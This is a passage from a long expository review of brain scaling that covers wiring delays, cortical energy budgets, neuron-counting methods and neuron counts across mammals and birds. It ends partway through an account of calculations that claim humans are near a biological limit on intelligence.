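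Long links reduce the number of processing steps between brain areas. In the macaque, the shortest route between two areas averaged 35 millimetres with long links and 30 without them. At 5 metres per second, the shorter route saves only a millisecond, while each extra step adds the delay of a synapse and the time a neuron needs to add up its inputs. Steps also lose information, since a single synapse fails to release its neurotransmitter for 50 to 90 per cent of spikes. Kaiser and Hilgetag concluded that brains balance short wiring against few processing steps. Their comparison doesn't prove that evolution favoured few steps in particular, though. Networks of the same size with random links needed almost as few steps as the best possible network, so this property is easy to get once a network has some long links.

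### How modules and hubs reduce the problem

A module is a group of units with many connections among themselves and few to the outside. Connecting each of a million neurons directly to every other takes about a trillion links. If the neurons form 1,000 modules of 1,000, fully connecting the neurons within every module takes only about a billion links in total. One link in each direction between every pair of modules adds 999,000 more, and a signal can then get from any neuron to any other in at most three steps.

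A hub cuts the long wiring further. If one module has links to and from each of the other 999, and no other modules connect directly, the network needs only 1,998 long links. Signals between ordinary modules then take up to five steps and all pass through the hub, so overloading or damaging it would disrupt the whole network. Adding more hubs and some direct links reduces this risk. Karbowski found that connections in the cat and macaque cortex do not follow the power law typical of networks dominated by a few enormous hubs.

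Modules help explain how regions stay connected in larger brains even as connections between individual neurons become sparser. In Karbowski's 2003 calculation, two cortical areas count as linked if any module in one reaches the other. Larger brains have more areas, but their long axons are also longer, and the two effects nearly cancel. He therefore expected the share of linked pairs to fall slowly with brain size or not at all. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* later found a moderate fall in primates, from 52 per cent of possible links in the Senegal galago, a small nocturnal primate, to between 31 and 37 per cent in great apes and humans. Links were also shorter relative to brain size in larger brains. The shortest links made up 36 per cent of connections in the galago, 41 per cent in the chimpanzee and 60 per cent in humans.

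### Does delay make a large brain less intelligent?

Wen and Chklovskii assume that delay is harmful because an animal has limited time to respond, and longer delays allow fewer successive steps in that time. This must be true for some tasks. If a decision needed ten successive crossings of the brain, doubling the number of neurons would raise the total travel time from about 200 to 280 milliseconds. That could matter to an animal dodging a predator, but it would matter much less to someone working on a proof for a week.

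Comparing species also suggests that extra neurons can more than make up for longer delays. Wen and Chklovskii estimated that signals take about 30 times as long to cross our cortex as a mouse's, yet we are far better at reasoning. A larger brain doesn't have to run more slowly overall, either. The frequencies of brain rhythms, the regular waves of activity in large groups of neurons, are often about the same in small and large brains. *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* reviews work by György Buzsáki and colleagues, who attributed this similarity to thicker and better insulated axons in larger brains.

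Whether a larger brain would think better therefore depends largely on how much difficult thinking relies on communication across the cortex. If most of the work happens inside modules that exchange only their results, a larger brain can add modules and lose little speed. If the work needs many rounds of exchange across the whole cortex, each added neuron slows the others, and at some size the lost speed could outweigh the benefit of more neurons. None of these studies measured which case is closer to the truth.

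Hofman argues that once most of a brain's mass consists of connections, further growth is unproductive, because longer conduction times cancel the benefit of the added units. He limits this claim to brains that keep the same ratio of interconnection as they grow, which primate brains have not done. As they grew, each neuron came to contact a smaller share of the others, and the links between areas became sparser and relatively shorter. Delay has clearly changed how large brains are organized, but the argument from connection counts implies a ceiling only for brains that do not reorganize as they grow.

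## How does the brain spend its energy?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and neurons use much of that to pump ions back across their membranes after signaling. More neurons, longer axons and faster firing all increase energy use, so a brain's energy supply limits how much it can do at once.

### What the energy pays for

Cells power their work with ATP, a small molecule that they make using glucose and oxygen and that releases energy when it splits. The sodium-potassium pump, a protein in the neuron's membrane, uses one ATP to push three sodium ions out and bring two potassium ions in. Dividing the estimated number of sodium ions that enter a neuron by three therefore gives most of its ATP use.

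Some sodium leaks into neurons all the time, so even a silent neuron must use energy to maintain its resting voltage. More enters during spikes and through the receiving cell's channels at synapses. Neurons also use ATP to release and recycle neurotransmitter, and for housekeeping such as replacing proteins and moving materials along axons.

Attwell and Laughlin (2001) added up the energy these processes use in the gray matter of rodents. AI Impacts, a research organisation, quotes their calculation for a single spike. Changing the voltage of the cell and its axon takes at least 288 million sodium ions. Attwell and Laughlin multiplied this by four because the sodium and potassium currents in the squid's giant axon overlap and partly cancel. Pumping the resulting 1.15 billion ions back out takes 384 million ATP molecules. They estimated that spikes took 47 per cent of signalling energy, currents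 in the receiving cells 34 per cent and resting voltages 13 per cent.

Recordings from mammalian cortical neurons showed that a spike lets in only about 24 per cent more sodium than the minimum, rather than four times the minimum as previously assumed. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) used the new value, which lowered the estimated energy use of spikes by 69 per cent. Their share of signalling energy fell to 21 per cent, while the share used by currents in the receiving cells rose to 50 per cent and that used to maintain resting voltages rose to 20 per cent. In the cerebellum, resting voltages take 54 per cent, mostly because its very numerous granule cells each have to maintain a long, thin axon.

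These budgets are models built from cell measurements, and they don't quite match what the tissue uses. Assuming that housekeeping takes a quarter of all energy, Howarth and colleagues predict that rat cortex uses 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, while the measured rate is 33 to 50. If housekeeping takes half, as some whole-brain studies suggest, the prediction rises to 41.

### How much firing the human cortex can afford

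Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled the rodent figures up to human neurons and asked how often they could fire on the energy available. He assumed that human neurons have the same kind of membrane and synapses as a rat's, but 2.5 times the length of axon and dendrite. Shared out among 19 billion cortical neurons, his calculation runs as follows:

1. The cortex burns 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP per glucose molecule and 475 grams of cortex, this gives about 3 billion ATP per second for each neuron.
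2. Blocking the sodium-potassium pump cuts the brain's energy use by about half, so the pumps get 1.5 billion.
3. A neuron's resting voltage takes 0.86 billion, and that of the supporting cells, called glia, about 0.3 billion per neuron.
4. Roughly 0.34 billion remains for spikes and the synaptic currents they cause.
5. One spike costs the pumps 2.2 billion ATP. More than half of this goes on currents in the cells that receive it, because an average neuron makes 17,500 synapses and Lennie assumed that half of them respond.

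Dividing 0.34 by 2.2 gives an average of about 0.16 spikes per second, or one every six seconds. Samuel Wang's group calculated a much higher maximum of about 7 spikes per second, averaged across all axons. If Lennie is right, a neuron sending a strong signal of ten spikes in a fifth of a second uses as much energy on spikes in that time as 312 neurons firing at the average rate. At an average of 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 spikes per second it would use more than the whole body.

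The estimated rate is sensitive to the assumptions because it depends on a small difference between large numbers. If the pumps get 60 per cent of the energy, the rate nearly doubles to 0.30 spikes per second, and if they get 40 per cent it drops to 0.02. Lennie also used an older, higher figure for the energy needed to produce a spike. Applying Howarth and colleagues' 69 per cent reduction to his figures raises the rate only to about 0.22, since most of the energy is used at the synapses. When he changed several assumptions at once to lower the energy per spike, he got 0.94. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but it is hard to reconcile this energy budget with an average of even a few spikes per second.

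In Lennie's comparison of humans and rats, a human spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's, but a gram of human cortex uses only a third as much glucose as a gram of rat cortex. A smaller share of our neurons must therefore be active at any moment.

The energy the brain uses ends up as heat. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, considers the limit on cooling the brain relatively tight, because the blood that cools it arrives at body temperature. At the blood flow he uses, 750 to 1,000 millilitres a minute, 20 watts would warm the blood by 0.3 to 0.4 degrees. Karbowski is less worried. Very thin fibres would overheat the brain, because they have so much membrane for their volume, but he calculated that they would have to be at least ten times thinner than the average real fibre.

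### Communication against computation

William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the energy differently in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021). They defined computation as the currents in a neuron's dendrites and cell body that combine its inputs and determine whether it fires, and communication as the spikes and neurotransmitter release that send the result to other cells. They estimated that cortical computation uses about 0.1 watts of ATP and communication about 3.5 watts.

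Levy and Calvert then used both energy figures to predict how many synaptic events a neuron should collect before it fires. Each further event makes the neuron's estimate of its input a little more precise, but the information gained grows only roughly as the logarithm of the number of events, *N*. In a simplified version of the argument, if energy use grew in proportion to *N* and nothing else used energy, the information per joule, ln *N*/*N*, would be highest at about three events. Because sending each output also takes a large fixed amount of energy, the neuron gets more information per joule by collecting many more events first. Levy and Calvert's two estimates of *N* were 2,500 and 2,000. If three in four transmissions fail and input cells fire as often as the receiving cell, 2,500 successful events require 10,000 synapses, which lies between the 5,000 often assumed for a human neuron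 and Lennie's figure of 17,500.

The 35-to-1 ratio is less certain than its precision suggests. In an earlier analysis with a narrower definition of computation, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998 per cent of the energy to communication, a ratio of about 50,000 to 1. By contrast, Lennie attributed 58 per cent of the energy of a spike to the dendrites and cell bodies, and 42 per cent to the axon and the release and recycling of neurotransmitter. Part of the difference arises because he ignored the myelinated axons that run through the white matter and listed the energy for resting voltages separately. Nobody has measured the energy used for computation and communication separately in a living cortex, so the ratio depends on how the two are defined. Long-distance signalling uses a lot of energy in all of these analyses, but the claim that computation uses almost none depends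 on Levy and Calvert's definitions.

### Bits per joule and bits per second

The firing rate at which a neuron carries the most information per second differs from the rate at which it carries the most information per unit of energy. Lennie drew on a 1996 analysis of this difference by Levy and Robert Baxter.

Suppose that in each fifth of a second a neuron is either silent, at a cost of 1 unit of energy, or strongly active, at a cost of 100. (Lennie's figures put the real ratio above 100.) If it is active in a share *p* of the intervals, it can transmit at most

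*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits per interval, at an average cost of 1 + 99*p*. Bits per interval are highest at *p* = 1/2, where the neuron sends 1 bit for 50.5 units. Bits per unit of energy are highest at a *p* of about 0.033, where it sends 0.21 bits for 4.3 units. The quiet neuron gets 2.5 times as much out of each unit of energy but sends only a fifth as much per interval. Being quieter still would not help, because the neuron would then spend most of its energy on its resting voltage while sending almost nothing.

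So a brain with a fixed energy budget does better with many quiet neurons than with a few busy ones, provided it can build and house them. The energy for one neuron at *p* = 1/2 would run about 12 quiet ones, which together could send 2.5 bits. Lennie estimated that the best share of active neurons is about 3 per cent, and noted that even this would use too much energy across the whole cortex at once.

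In the same example, doubling the energy per neuron from its most efficient level would raise the information sent by about 85 per cent. A brain tuned for efficiency therefore runs well below its maximum, and could do more with the same cells if it had more energy.

Measurements from the blowfly's eye support the trade-off. In *The metabolic cost of neural information*, Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson (1998) recorded from cells that carried known amounts of information. Sending one bit used about 10,000 ATP molecules at a single chemical synapse, and 1 million to 10 million when a whole cell signalled it by its voltage or by spikes. The researchers concluded that weak, low-capacity pathways use less energy per bit, which favours spreading information over several of them.

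*Fly photoreceptors demonstrate energy-information trade-offs in neural coding* compared light-sensing cells from four species of fly. Staying ready in the dark took about 20 per cent of a cell's maximum energy use, so each cell used less energy per bit as the light grew brighter and it sent more information. Between species, the cells' rates ranged from about 200 to 1,000 bits per second, and the cells with higher capacity used more energy per bit. High capacity takes extra energy even when the cell isn't using it, which would select against more capacity than an animal needs.

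### What happens when food is short

If energy constrains thinking, a brain short of food should perform worse or use less energy. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) underfed male mice over two to three weeks until they fell to 85 per cent of their normal weight. They let the mice eat their fill before each recording so that short-term hunger would not affect the results.

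Neurons in the visual cortex of underfed mice spent 29 per cent less ATP on the currents that excite them than those of well-fed mice. They still fired as often, because their resting voltage was closer to the firing threshold and each unit of current changed the voltage more. But they were less precise, because small random fluctuations set off spikes more easily, and their preference for lines at a particular angle was 32 per cent broader. In a water maze where mice had to tell two striped patterns apart to find a platform, the two groups did equally well when the stripes' angles differed by 10 degrees, but the underfed mice did worse at 7.5 degrees.

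This is good evidence that precision takes energy and that a cortex can use less energy by being less precise, but it doesn't show that the neurons had run out of fuel. Raising the underfed mice's level of leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, restored their coding to normal while they were still thin. The cortex was responding to a signal about the body's reserves, and it could evidently have kept using as much energy as before. In a follow-up, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024) found no significant drop in energy use or precision in female mice, whose leptin barely fell, though they could not rule out a smaller effect.

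The 2022 paper cites fruit fly experiments that come closer to showing a true limit. Starved flies shut down the pathway that forms long-term memories. When experimenters switched it back on, the flies could form the memories again, but fewer survived. A loss of fitness like this can keep a brain performing below what its cells could do.

### Do human neurons run more cheaply?

One study suggests that the energy limit is looser for human neurons. Lou Beaulieu-Laroche, Mark Harnett and colleagues, in *Allometric rules for mammalian cortical layer 5 neuron biophysics* (2021), recorded from the same type of large cortical neuron in ten mammals, from the Etruscan shrew to humans. As Werbos and Wack summarise the results in *Beyond scaling* (2026), larger neurons have less membrane for their volume, but in nine of the ten species they make up for it by packing more ion channels into each patch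 of membrane, so the number of channels per cubic millimetre of cortex stays about the same.

Human neurons have far fewer potassium channels, and far fewer of the HCN channels that help set the resting voltage, than their size predicts. The 2026 review *One Disorder, Two Brains* puts the total ion flow these channels allow in a given volume of human cortex at about a quarter of the expected value.

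The researchers inferred the energy saving from the channels they measured, but did not measure ATP use. The inference is reasonable, because HCN channels let some sodium in at rest and the cell uses energy to pump it back out. However, the human tissue came from patients having brain surgery, so it may not be typical. According to MIT News, the researchers believe the lower channel density may free energy for more complicated synaptic connections or faster firing. Werbos and Wack suggest the saving went into long-distance wiring, which is also a conjecture.

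Lennie assumed in his energy budget that each patch of human membrane takes as much energy to maintain at rest as a rat's. If it took half as much, each neuron would have another 0.43 billion ATP per second, and the firing rate the budget could support would rise from 0.16 to about 0.35 spikes per second. Even with this large saving, most cortical neurons would be quiet most of the time.

### The cost of thinking hard

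Jamadar (2025) reviewed the energy demands of cognition and estimated that effortful, goal-directed thought uses only about 5 per cent more energy than rest. For a 20-watt brain, that is 1 extra watt, or about 7 kilocalories over an eight-hour working day.

Energy use can change more in individual regions than in the brain as a whole. Lennie cites scans in which the visual cortex used about 50 per cent more glucose when people watched a flickering pattern than when they had their eyes closed. The brain mostly redistributes its energy, increasing the supply where neurons are busy, and he suggested that attention may exist partly to allocate it. A day of hard thinking uses too little energy for mental fatigue to come from the whole brain running out of fuel, but a shortage in one region is harder to rule out.

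Most of the energy a brain uses is thus needed whether or not its owner is thinking hard. In young children, whose brains are still growing connections, the brain uses about half of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). By Lennie's estimate, the adult cortex uses 44 per cent of the brain's energy, or about 9 watts. Doubling the number of neurons in the cortex, with the same energy use per neuron, would add roughly 180 kilocalories a day. That is a burden for an animal that has to find its own food but a small one for most people today.

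## What do neuron counts in other animals show?

The limits on wiring and energy depend on how many neurons a brain has, but researchers long compared species by brain mass because they had few reliable neuron counts. The capybara, a giant South American rodent, has a heavier brain than the capuchin monkey (75 grams versus 52), yet the monkey's behaviour is much more varied. Herculano-Houzel (2009) argued in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that comparisons by brain mass rest on a false assumption, because equally heavy brains from different orders of mammals can hold very different numbers of neurons.

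### How to count neurons by dissolving a brain

Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a counting method, the isotropic fractionator, in 2005. It produced the usual figure of 86 billion for the human brain. It relies on each neuron having one nucleus, and works in four steps:

1. Researchers preserve the brain, cut it into regions and weigh the pieces.
2. They grind each piece in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves the nuclei floating in the liquid.
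3. They add a dye that makes DNA glow, shake the liquid until it is even, and count the nuclei in several tiny samples under a microscope. Multiplying the nuclei per millilitre by the total volume gives the number of cells.
4. They add an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons but not of other cells, and check at least 500 nuclei for it.

If a piece of tissue yields 200 millilitres of liquid with a million nuclei per millilitre, and 30 per cent of the nuclei carry NeuN, the piece held 200 million cells, including 60 million neurons.

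In stereology, the older method, researchers count cells inside small frames on thin slices of intact tissue and scale up to the whole region. The slices have to represent the region fairly, which is hard when neuron density varies. Dissolving the tissue avoids that problem but destroys all information about how the cells were arranged. *Total Number Is Important*, a defence of stereology, adds that researchers must cut out the region exactly before dissolving it, which rules out very small regions and single layers.

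Grinding can also rupture nuclei and lower the count, according to *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* (2026). Some neurons, such as the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, lack detectable NeuN. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats these cells as too few to matter for the totals. Goriely notes that the amount of NeuN in a neuron also changes as the cell matures.

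Counts from repeated samples of one suspension usually vary by 10 per cent or less. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* reports similar results from the method, an automated version of it and stereology in one chimpanzee's visual cortex. The small number of brains is a bigger worry, since the elephant and brown bear counts come from one animal each. Even for the human cortex, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Twofold differences between species therefore call for caution, but the method is unlikely to account for tenfold ones.

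### The rodent rule and the primate rule

Researchers describe how brain mass *M* grows with the number of neurons *N* with the rule *M* = *cN*^*a*, where *c* and *a* are constants for a group of animals. Mass grows in proportion to the number of neurons if *a* is 1, and faster if *a* is larger.

Brain mass grows as a power of the number of neurons. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* gives an exponent of 1.499 for rodents and rabbits, and *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.130 for primates. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies brain mass by about 2.8 in rodents and rabbits and by about 2.2 in primates.

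The difference arises because larger rodent brains have larger neurons, while most primate neurons are about the same size in large and small brains. According to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, the number of neurons per gram falls as the 0.367 power of brain mass in rodents and the 0.123 power in primates. A tenfold increase in brain mass therefore means 57 per cent fewer neurons per gram in rodents, but only 25 per cent fewer in primates.

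Under the rodent rule, a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing roughly 33 kilograms. A golden hamster has about 84 million neurons, as Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022) report in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, and a brain of about one gram. Getting from 84 million to our 86 billion takes ten doublings. Each doubling multiplies brain mass by 2.83, so ten multiply it by about 32,500.

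Published estimates of the mass include 35 kilograms and 45 kilograms. The higher figure, from Scientific American, is for a brain with 100 billion neurons, the number textbooks used to give for humans. The lower one is for 86 billion. Going from 86 to 100 billion neurons multiplies the mass by (100/86)^1.5, or about 1.25, which turns 35 kilograms into 44.

Both estimates are uncertain because they extrapolate far beyond the largest living rodent's brain, which weighs 75 grams. The published margin on the exponent is ±0.107, which over ten doublings of neuron count is enough to give the hamster calculation a range of about 15 to 68 kilograms. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also give a rule for all non-primate mammals, including much larger animals, with an exponent of 1.291. By that rule, a brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh roughly 6 kilograms. All of these figures are far above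 the 1.5 kilograms of the human brains in the count, so primate tissue does have an advantage, but its size depends heavily on the comparison.

The primate rule predicts a brain mass of about 1.6 kilograms for 86 billion neurons, close to the human brain's real mass. It fits the human cortex less well. In the 2025 comparison, it predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a brain of our size, about 50% more than the 16.3 billion researchers counted.

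### Counts for eight animals

The table gives neuron counts in billions. The last column covers the cortex for mammals and the pallium for birds. The pallium is the wider forebrain region that includes the birds' counterpart of the cortex.

| Animal | Brain mass in grams | Whole brain | Cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,500 | 86 | 16 |
| Chimpanzee | 450 | about 28, from the primate rule | 6 to 7 |
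| African elephant | 4,400 | 257 | 5.6 |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,600 | no count | 37 by stereology, about 3 from a scaling rule |
| Minke whale | 2,700 | 57 | 3.2 from dissolved tissue, 12.8 by stereology |
| Rhesus macaque | 93 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Raven | 14 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The elephant shows that the total number of neurons does not determine intelligence. It has three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, possibly to control the trunk (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014, *The elephant brain in numbers*). The elephant's cortex weighs about twice as much as ours but has a third as many neurons.

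### Do whales have more cortical neurons than people?

If intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cortex, the pilot whale is the hardest animal to explain. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used stereology on one hemisphere from each of ten pilot whales killed in a Faroe Islands hunt. They estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, the main part of the cortex, with individual whales ranging from 29 to 46 billion. That is almost twice the human figure by the same method, and they concluded that neuron count cannot explain why humans outperform whales.

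Herculano-Houzel's group had predicted only about 3 billion cortical neurons, based on the scaling rule for cattle, deer and other hoofed relatives of whales. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, who include Herculano-Houzel, tested the rule on a minke whale. They dissolved half the brain, counted the neurons in the cortex and doubled the result to get 3.2 billion. This is close to the 3.4 billion that the rule for non-primate mammals predicts for a cortex of that mass, and far below the 12.8 billion that an earlier stereological study had reported for the species.

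They blame the higher figure on too little sampling. The earlier team examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 possible slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, on average fewer than one per counting frame. The pilot whale study also counted few cells, about 198 neurons per animal.

The small number of neurons counted doesn't fully explain the gap, though. A random sample of 200 has a counting error of about 7 per cent, and small samples should make some estimates too low and others too high. All ten pilot whales came out about ten times above the prediction. For error to produce such a consistent excess, the counts would have to be biased, for example by slices from unusually dense areas or by other cells mistaken for neurons.

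The lower count could be wrong too. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that they found about as many non-neuronal cells as the earlier minke study had. But their method gets that number by subtracting the neurons it detects from all cells. If the antibody had missed 10 billion neurons, those would be only about 7 per cent of the 133 billion cells recorded as non-neuronal, and the two studies would still roughly agree. Neither team used both methods on the same whale, although researchers had done this with the chimpanzee.

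The lower count is more plausible because it fits the pattern in dozens of other species. The pilot whale estimate implies around 31,000 neurons per milligram of gray matter, over ten times the density in the minke. An early direct count in the fin whale gave 6,500 to 7,000 per milligram, which is between the two. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* (2019) estimated whale totals by multiplying the area and thickness of the cortex by its average density. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that such averages can give every layer equal weight, even though the outermost layer in whales is thick and has few neurons.

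If the pilot whale has 37 billion cortical neurons, neuron count alone does not determine intelligence. If it has 3 billion, humans probably have more cortical neurons than any other animal.

### Birds pack neurons more densely

In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in the brains of parrots, songbirds and several other birds. Parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows and ravens, had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, according to *Bird brains*. A macaw's pallium has slightly more neurons than a macaque's cortex, though the macaque's whole brain is more than four times as heavy.

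Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain than mammals do. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports, based on the same data, that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum and songbirds have 0.98, while mammals average 0.26.

Some birds have less dense brains. Emus, pigeons and the red junglefowl, the ancestor of the chicken, have fewer neurons than songbirds and parrots, according to *Investigation of structural and neurobiochemical differences in brains*. Kverková and colleagues found that one scaling rule fitted songbirds, parrots, owls, hawks and falcons as well as monkeys and apes.

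A human-sized brain is about 70 times as heavy as a macaw's. By a rough calculation, a macaw brain scaled up to that size would have about 130 billion neurons, around 80 billion of them in the pallium, if neuron density fell with size at the primate rate. At the rodent rate, it would have about 46 billion, with 28 billion in the pallium. Either way, the pallium would have more neurons than the human cortex, which has 16 billion. This extrapolation is as speculative as the 33-kilogram rodent, and no bird has a brain that large to check it against. But it shows that the human number of cortical neurons is not an obvious maximum for a 1.5-kilogram brain.

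However, more neurons may not mean proportionally more computing. If gray matter in birds has as many synapses per cubic millimetre as it does in mammals, a brain with twice as many neurons per gram has half as many synapses per neuron. Birds then have an advantage only if the number of neurons matters more than the number of synapses, which neuron counts cannot show.

### Pigeon neurons use less glucose

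*Scaling of Brain Metabolism* found that, across six mammal species, glucose use per gram of brain rises almost exactly in proportion to neurons per gram, so the average neuron uses nearly the same amount of energy in each species. If that amount were fixed for all neurons, each added neuron would raise the brain's energy use by the same amount.

In 2022, Kaya von Eugen and colleagues injected pigeons with radioactive glucose and used PET scans to measure how fast the birds' brains took it up. In awake pigeons, the average neuron used about 1.9 billionths of a micromole of glucose per minute, a third of the mammalian average. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would use about 7 watts instead of 20.

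Some other animals therefore have neurons that use less energy than mammalian neurons do, and the human brain's energy budget does not by itself set a maximum number of neurons. Human neurons may also use less energy than their size suggests, if their low density of ion channels saves as much as some researchers infer.

The pigeon result covers only one species, and it may not hold for parrots or crows, whose neurons are more densely packed. A neuron might also use less glucose because it fires less often or has fewer synapses, in which case it would probably do less work too. Measuring glucose per neuron cannot distinguish this from greater efficiency.

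### How often evolution changed the rules

Kverková and colleagues (2022) investigated when birds and mammals evolved their dense brains. They counted neurons in 107 reptile species and 37 bird species and added published counts, for a total of 251 species. They then fitted a model of how neuron number changes with brain and body size along the branches of the family tree, and used it to detect where that relationship had shifted.

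One study found only four major shifts in the number of neurons for a given body size in over 300 million years of evolution. They came with the origins of birds, mammals, the group of land birds that includes songbirds and parrots, and the group made up of monkeys and apes. Birds and mammals have on average about 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same body mass. The goldcrest, a songbird weighing 4.5 grams, has 164 million neurons, while a 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has 83 million.

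Kverková and colleagues take the small number of shifts as a sign of strong constraints. They suggest that warm-bloodedness loosened one constraint, since extra neurons add relatively little to the energy use of an animal that already burns a lot. But a constraint that gives way after tens of millions of years is not a physical maximum. A biologist who had seen only reptiles might have put the limit on neurons at a twentieth of what a mammal of the same size has.

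The number of shifts is low partly because Kverková and colleagues reported only those that affected groups of more than three species. This leaves out single species that are exceptions. The raccoon has about twice as many neurons as its brain size predicts, and the brown bear has about a quarter of the predicted number in its cortex. The data also covered only a small fraction of living species, so more shifts may turn up.

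No separate shift occurred on the human branch, so human intelligence did not need a new kind of brain tissue. This weakens the argument that human intelligence is near a ceiling because people already have an exceptional brain design that evolution could hardly improve. The four earlier shifts give little basis for estimating the odds of another.

### How well do neuron counts predict behaviour?

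In 2005 Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke of the University of Bremen reviewed traits that might explain why intelligence differs between species. Cortical neuron number and signal speed correlated best with intelligence, ahead of brain size, whether absolute or relative to body size. Roth therefore attributes the inefficiency of elephant and whale brains partly to their widely spaced cells. The review used a rough measure of intelligence, based on the complexity of behaviour, and its neuron estimates mostly predate the dissolving method.

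Birds offer a more systematic test because birdwatchers publish reports of unusual feeding behaviour, such as a species using a new food or technique. Daniel Sol and colleagues (2022) compared the frequency of these innovations with estimated neuron numbers in 111 species. Species with more neurons in the pallium innovated more, as *Recent developments in parrot cognition* also notes. But these species also have larger brains and spend longer developing after hatching, which gives them more time to learn, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the extra neurons.

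Breeding experiments come closer to showing cause and effect. In *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, researchers counted neurons in guppies from lines that others had bred for large or small brains, and found that the number of neurons had changed along with brain size. In earlier tests, females from the large-brained lines had been better at learning to tell different numbers of objects apart. But guppies have tiny brains, and the benefit may not continue in a brain with billions of neurons.

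Ravens show that the link between neuron count and cognitive skill can be loose. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) compared ravens with great apes on tasks such as tracking hidden objects, judging quantities and following a person's gaze. The ravens did about as well overall, although a raven's pallium has only about a fifth as many neurons as a chimpanzee's cortex. Either the chimpanzee's extra neurons add little to these skills, or each neuron contributes more in birds, or the tasks are too easy to reveal the difference. The 2025 *NSF Workshop Report* on measuring animal intelligence also describes crows performing as well as some primates, despite having much smaller brains that lack the layered structure of a mammal's cortex.

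Neurons also differ from one species to another. Based on their count of its neurons, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues place the minke whale between monkeys and great apes in expected ability, but only if its neurons are as capable as those of monkeys and great apes. They doubt this because minke neurons have shorter, less branched dendrites and fewer contact points for synapses than giraffe neurons, and contain a protein that may make them use part of their energy to generate heat.

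### The dispute over *Tyrannosaurus*

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel extended the inference from neuron counts to cognitive ability as far as *Tyrannosaurus rex*. She estimated the dinosaur's brain size from the space inside its skull and used a rule from living birds to calculate that it had about 3 billion neurons in the telencephalon, the division of the brain that contains the pallium. That is comparable to a baboon's count, and she suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* might have had baboon-like cognitive abilities.

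Kai Caspar and colleagues (2024) reached much lower numbers. A dinosaur's brain may have filled only part of its braincase, as a crocodile's does, and its neurons may have been as sparse as a reptile's. With the crocodile as a model, the count falls to a few hundred million. The choice of living relative matters because, in Kverková and colleagues' data, birds have about 17 times as many neurons in the telencephalon as reptiles of the same body mass. Caspar and colleagues also argued that even a correct count would be a poor guide to an extinct animal's behaviour or intelligence.

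Predictions about brains larger than ours have a similar problem. To estimate what a brain with 32 billion cortical neurons could do, a researcher has to assume how such a brain would be built and how ability rises with neuron number. If the lower whale counts are right, no living animal has more cortical neurons than we do, so researchers have no species on which to test either assumption above the human count.

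## Do the calculations that place humans near the limit hold up?

The argument that humans are near the limit rests mostly on two calculations. In 1995, Peter Cochrane and two colleagues at the research laboratories of BT, the British telephone company, estimated how fast a brain could search its memories. In 2001, Michel Hofman extended the growth trends of primate brains to sizes that no primate has reached, and his 2014 review cites the BT work in support. Both calculations use another quantity in place of intelligence, and their results depend largely on which quantity is used.

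### Intelligence as a search through memory

In *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick (1995) define an intelligent system as one that compares its surroundings with stored memories. The more memories it compares in a given time, the more intelligent it is. They assume each synapse stores a memory, so an incoming signal has to reach every synapse.

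If each neuron passes a signal to *I* synapses, the signal reaches *I*² synapses after two steps and *I*^*P* after *P* steps. Reaching all *M* synapses therefore takes *P* = log *M* / log *I* steps, each with a synaptic delay of 2 milliseconds. More connections mean fewer steps but more wiring. Cochrane and colleagues count *I* × *M*/2 paths and let the brain's volume grow in proportion, so its width grows as the cube root of *I*. With 10^15 synapses and signals travelling at 10 metres per second, they compare three brains:

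| Connections per neuron | Steps | Diameter | Delay at synapses | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| 10,000 (the human brain) | 4 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| 10^15 (everything connected) | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms |

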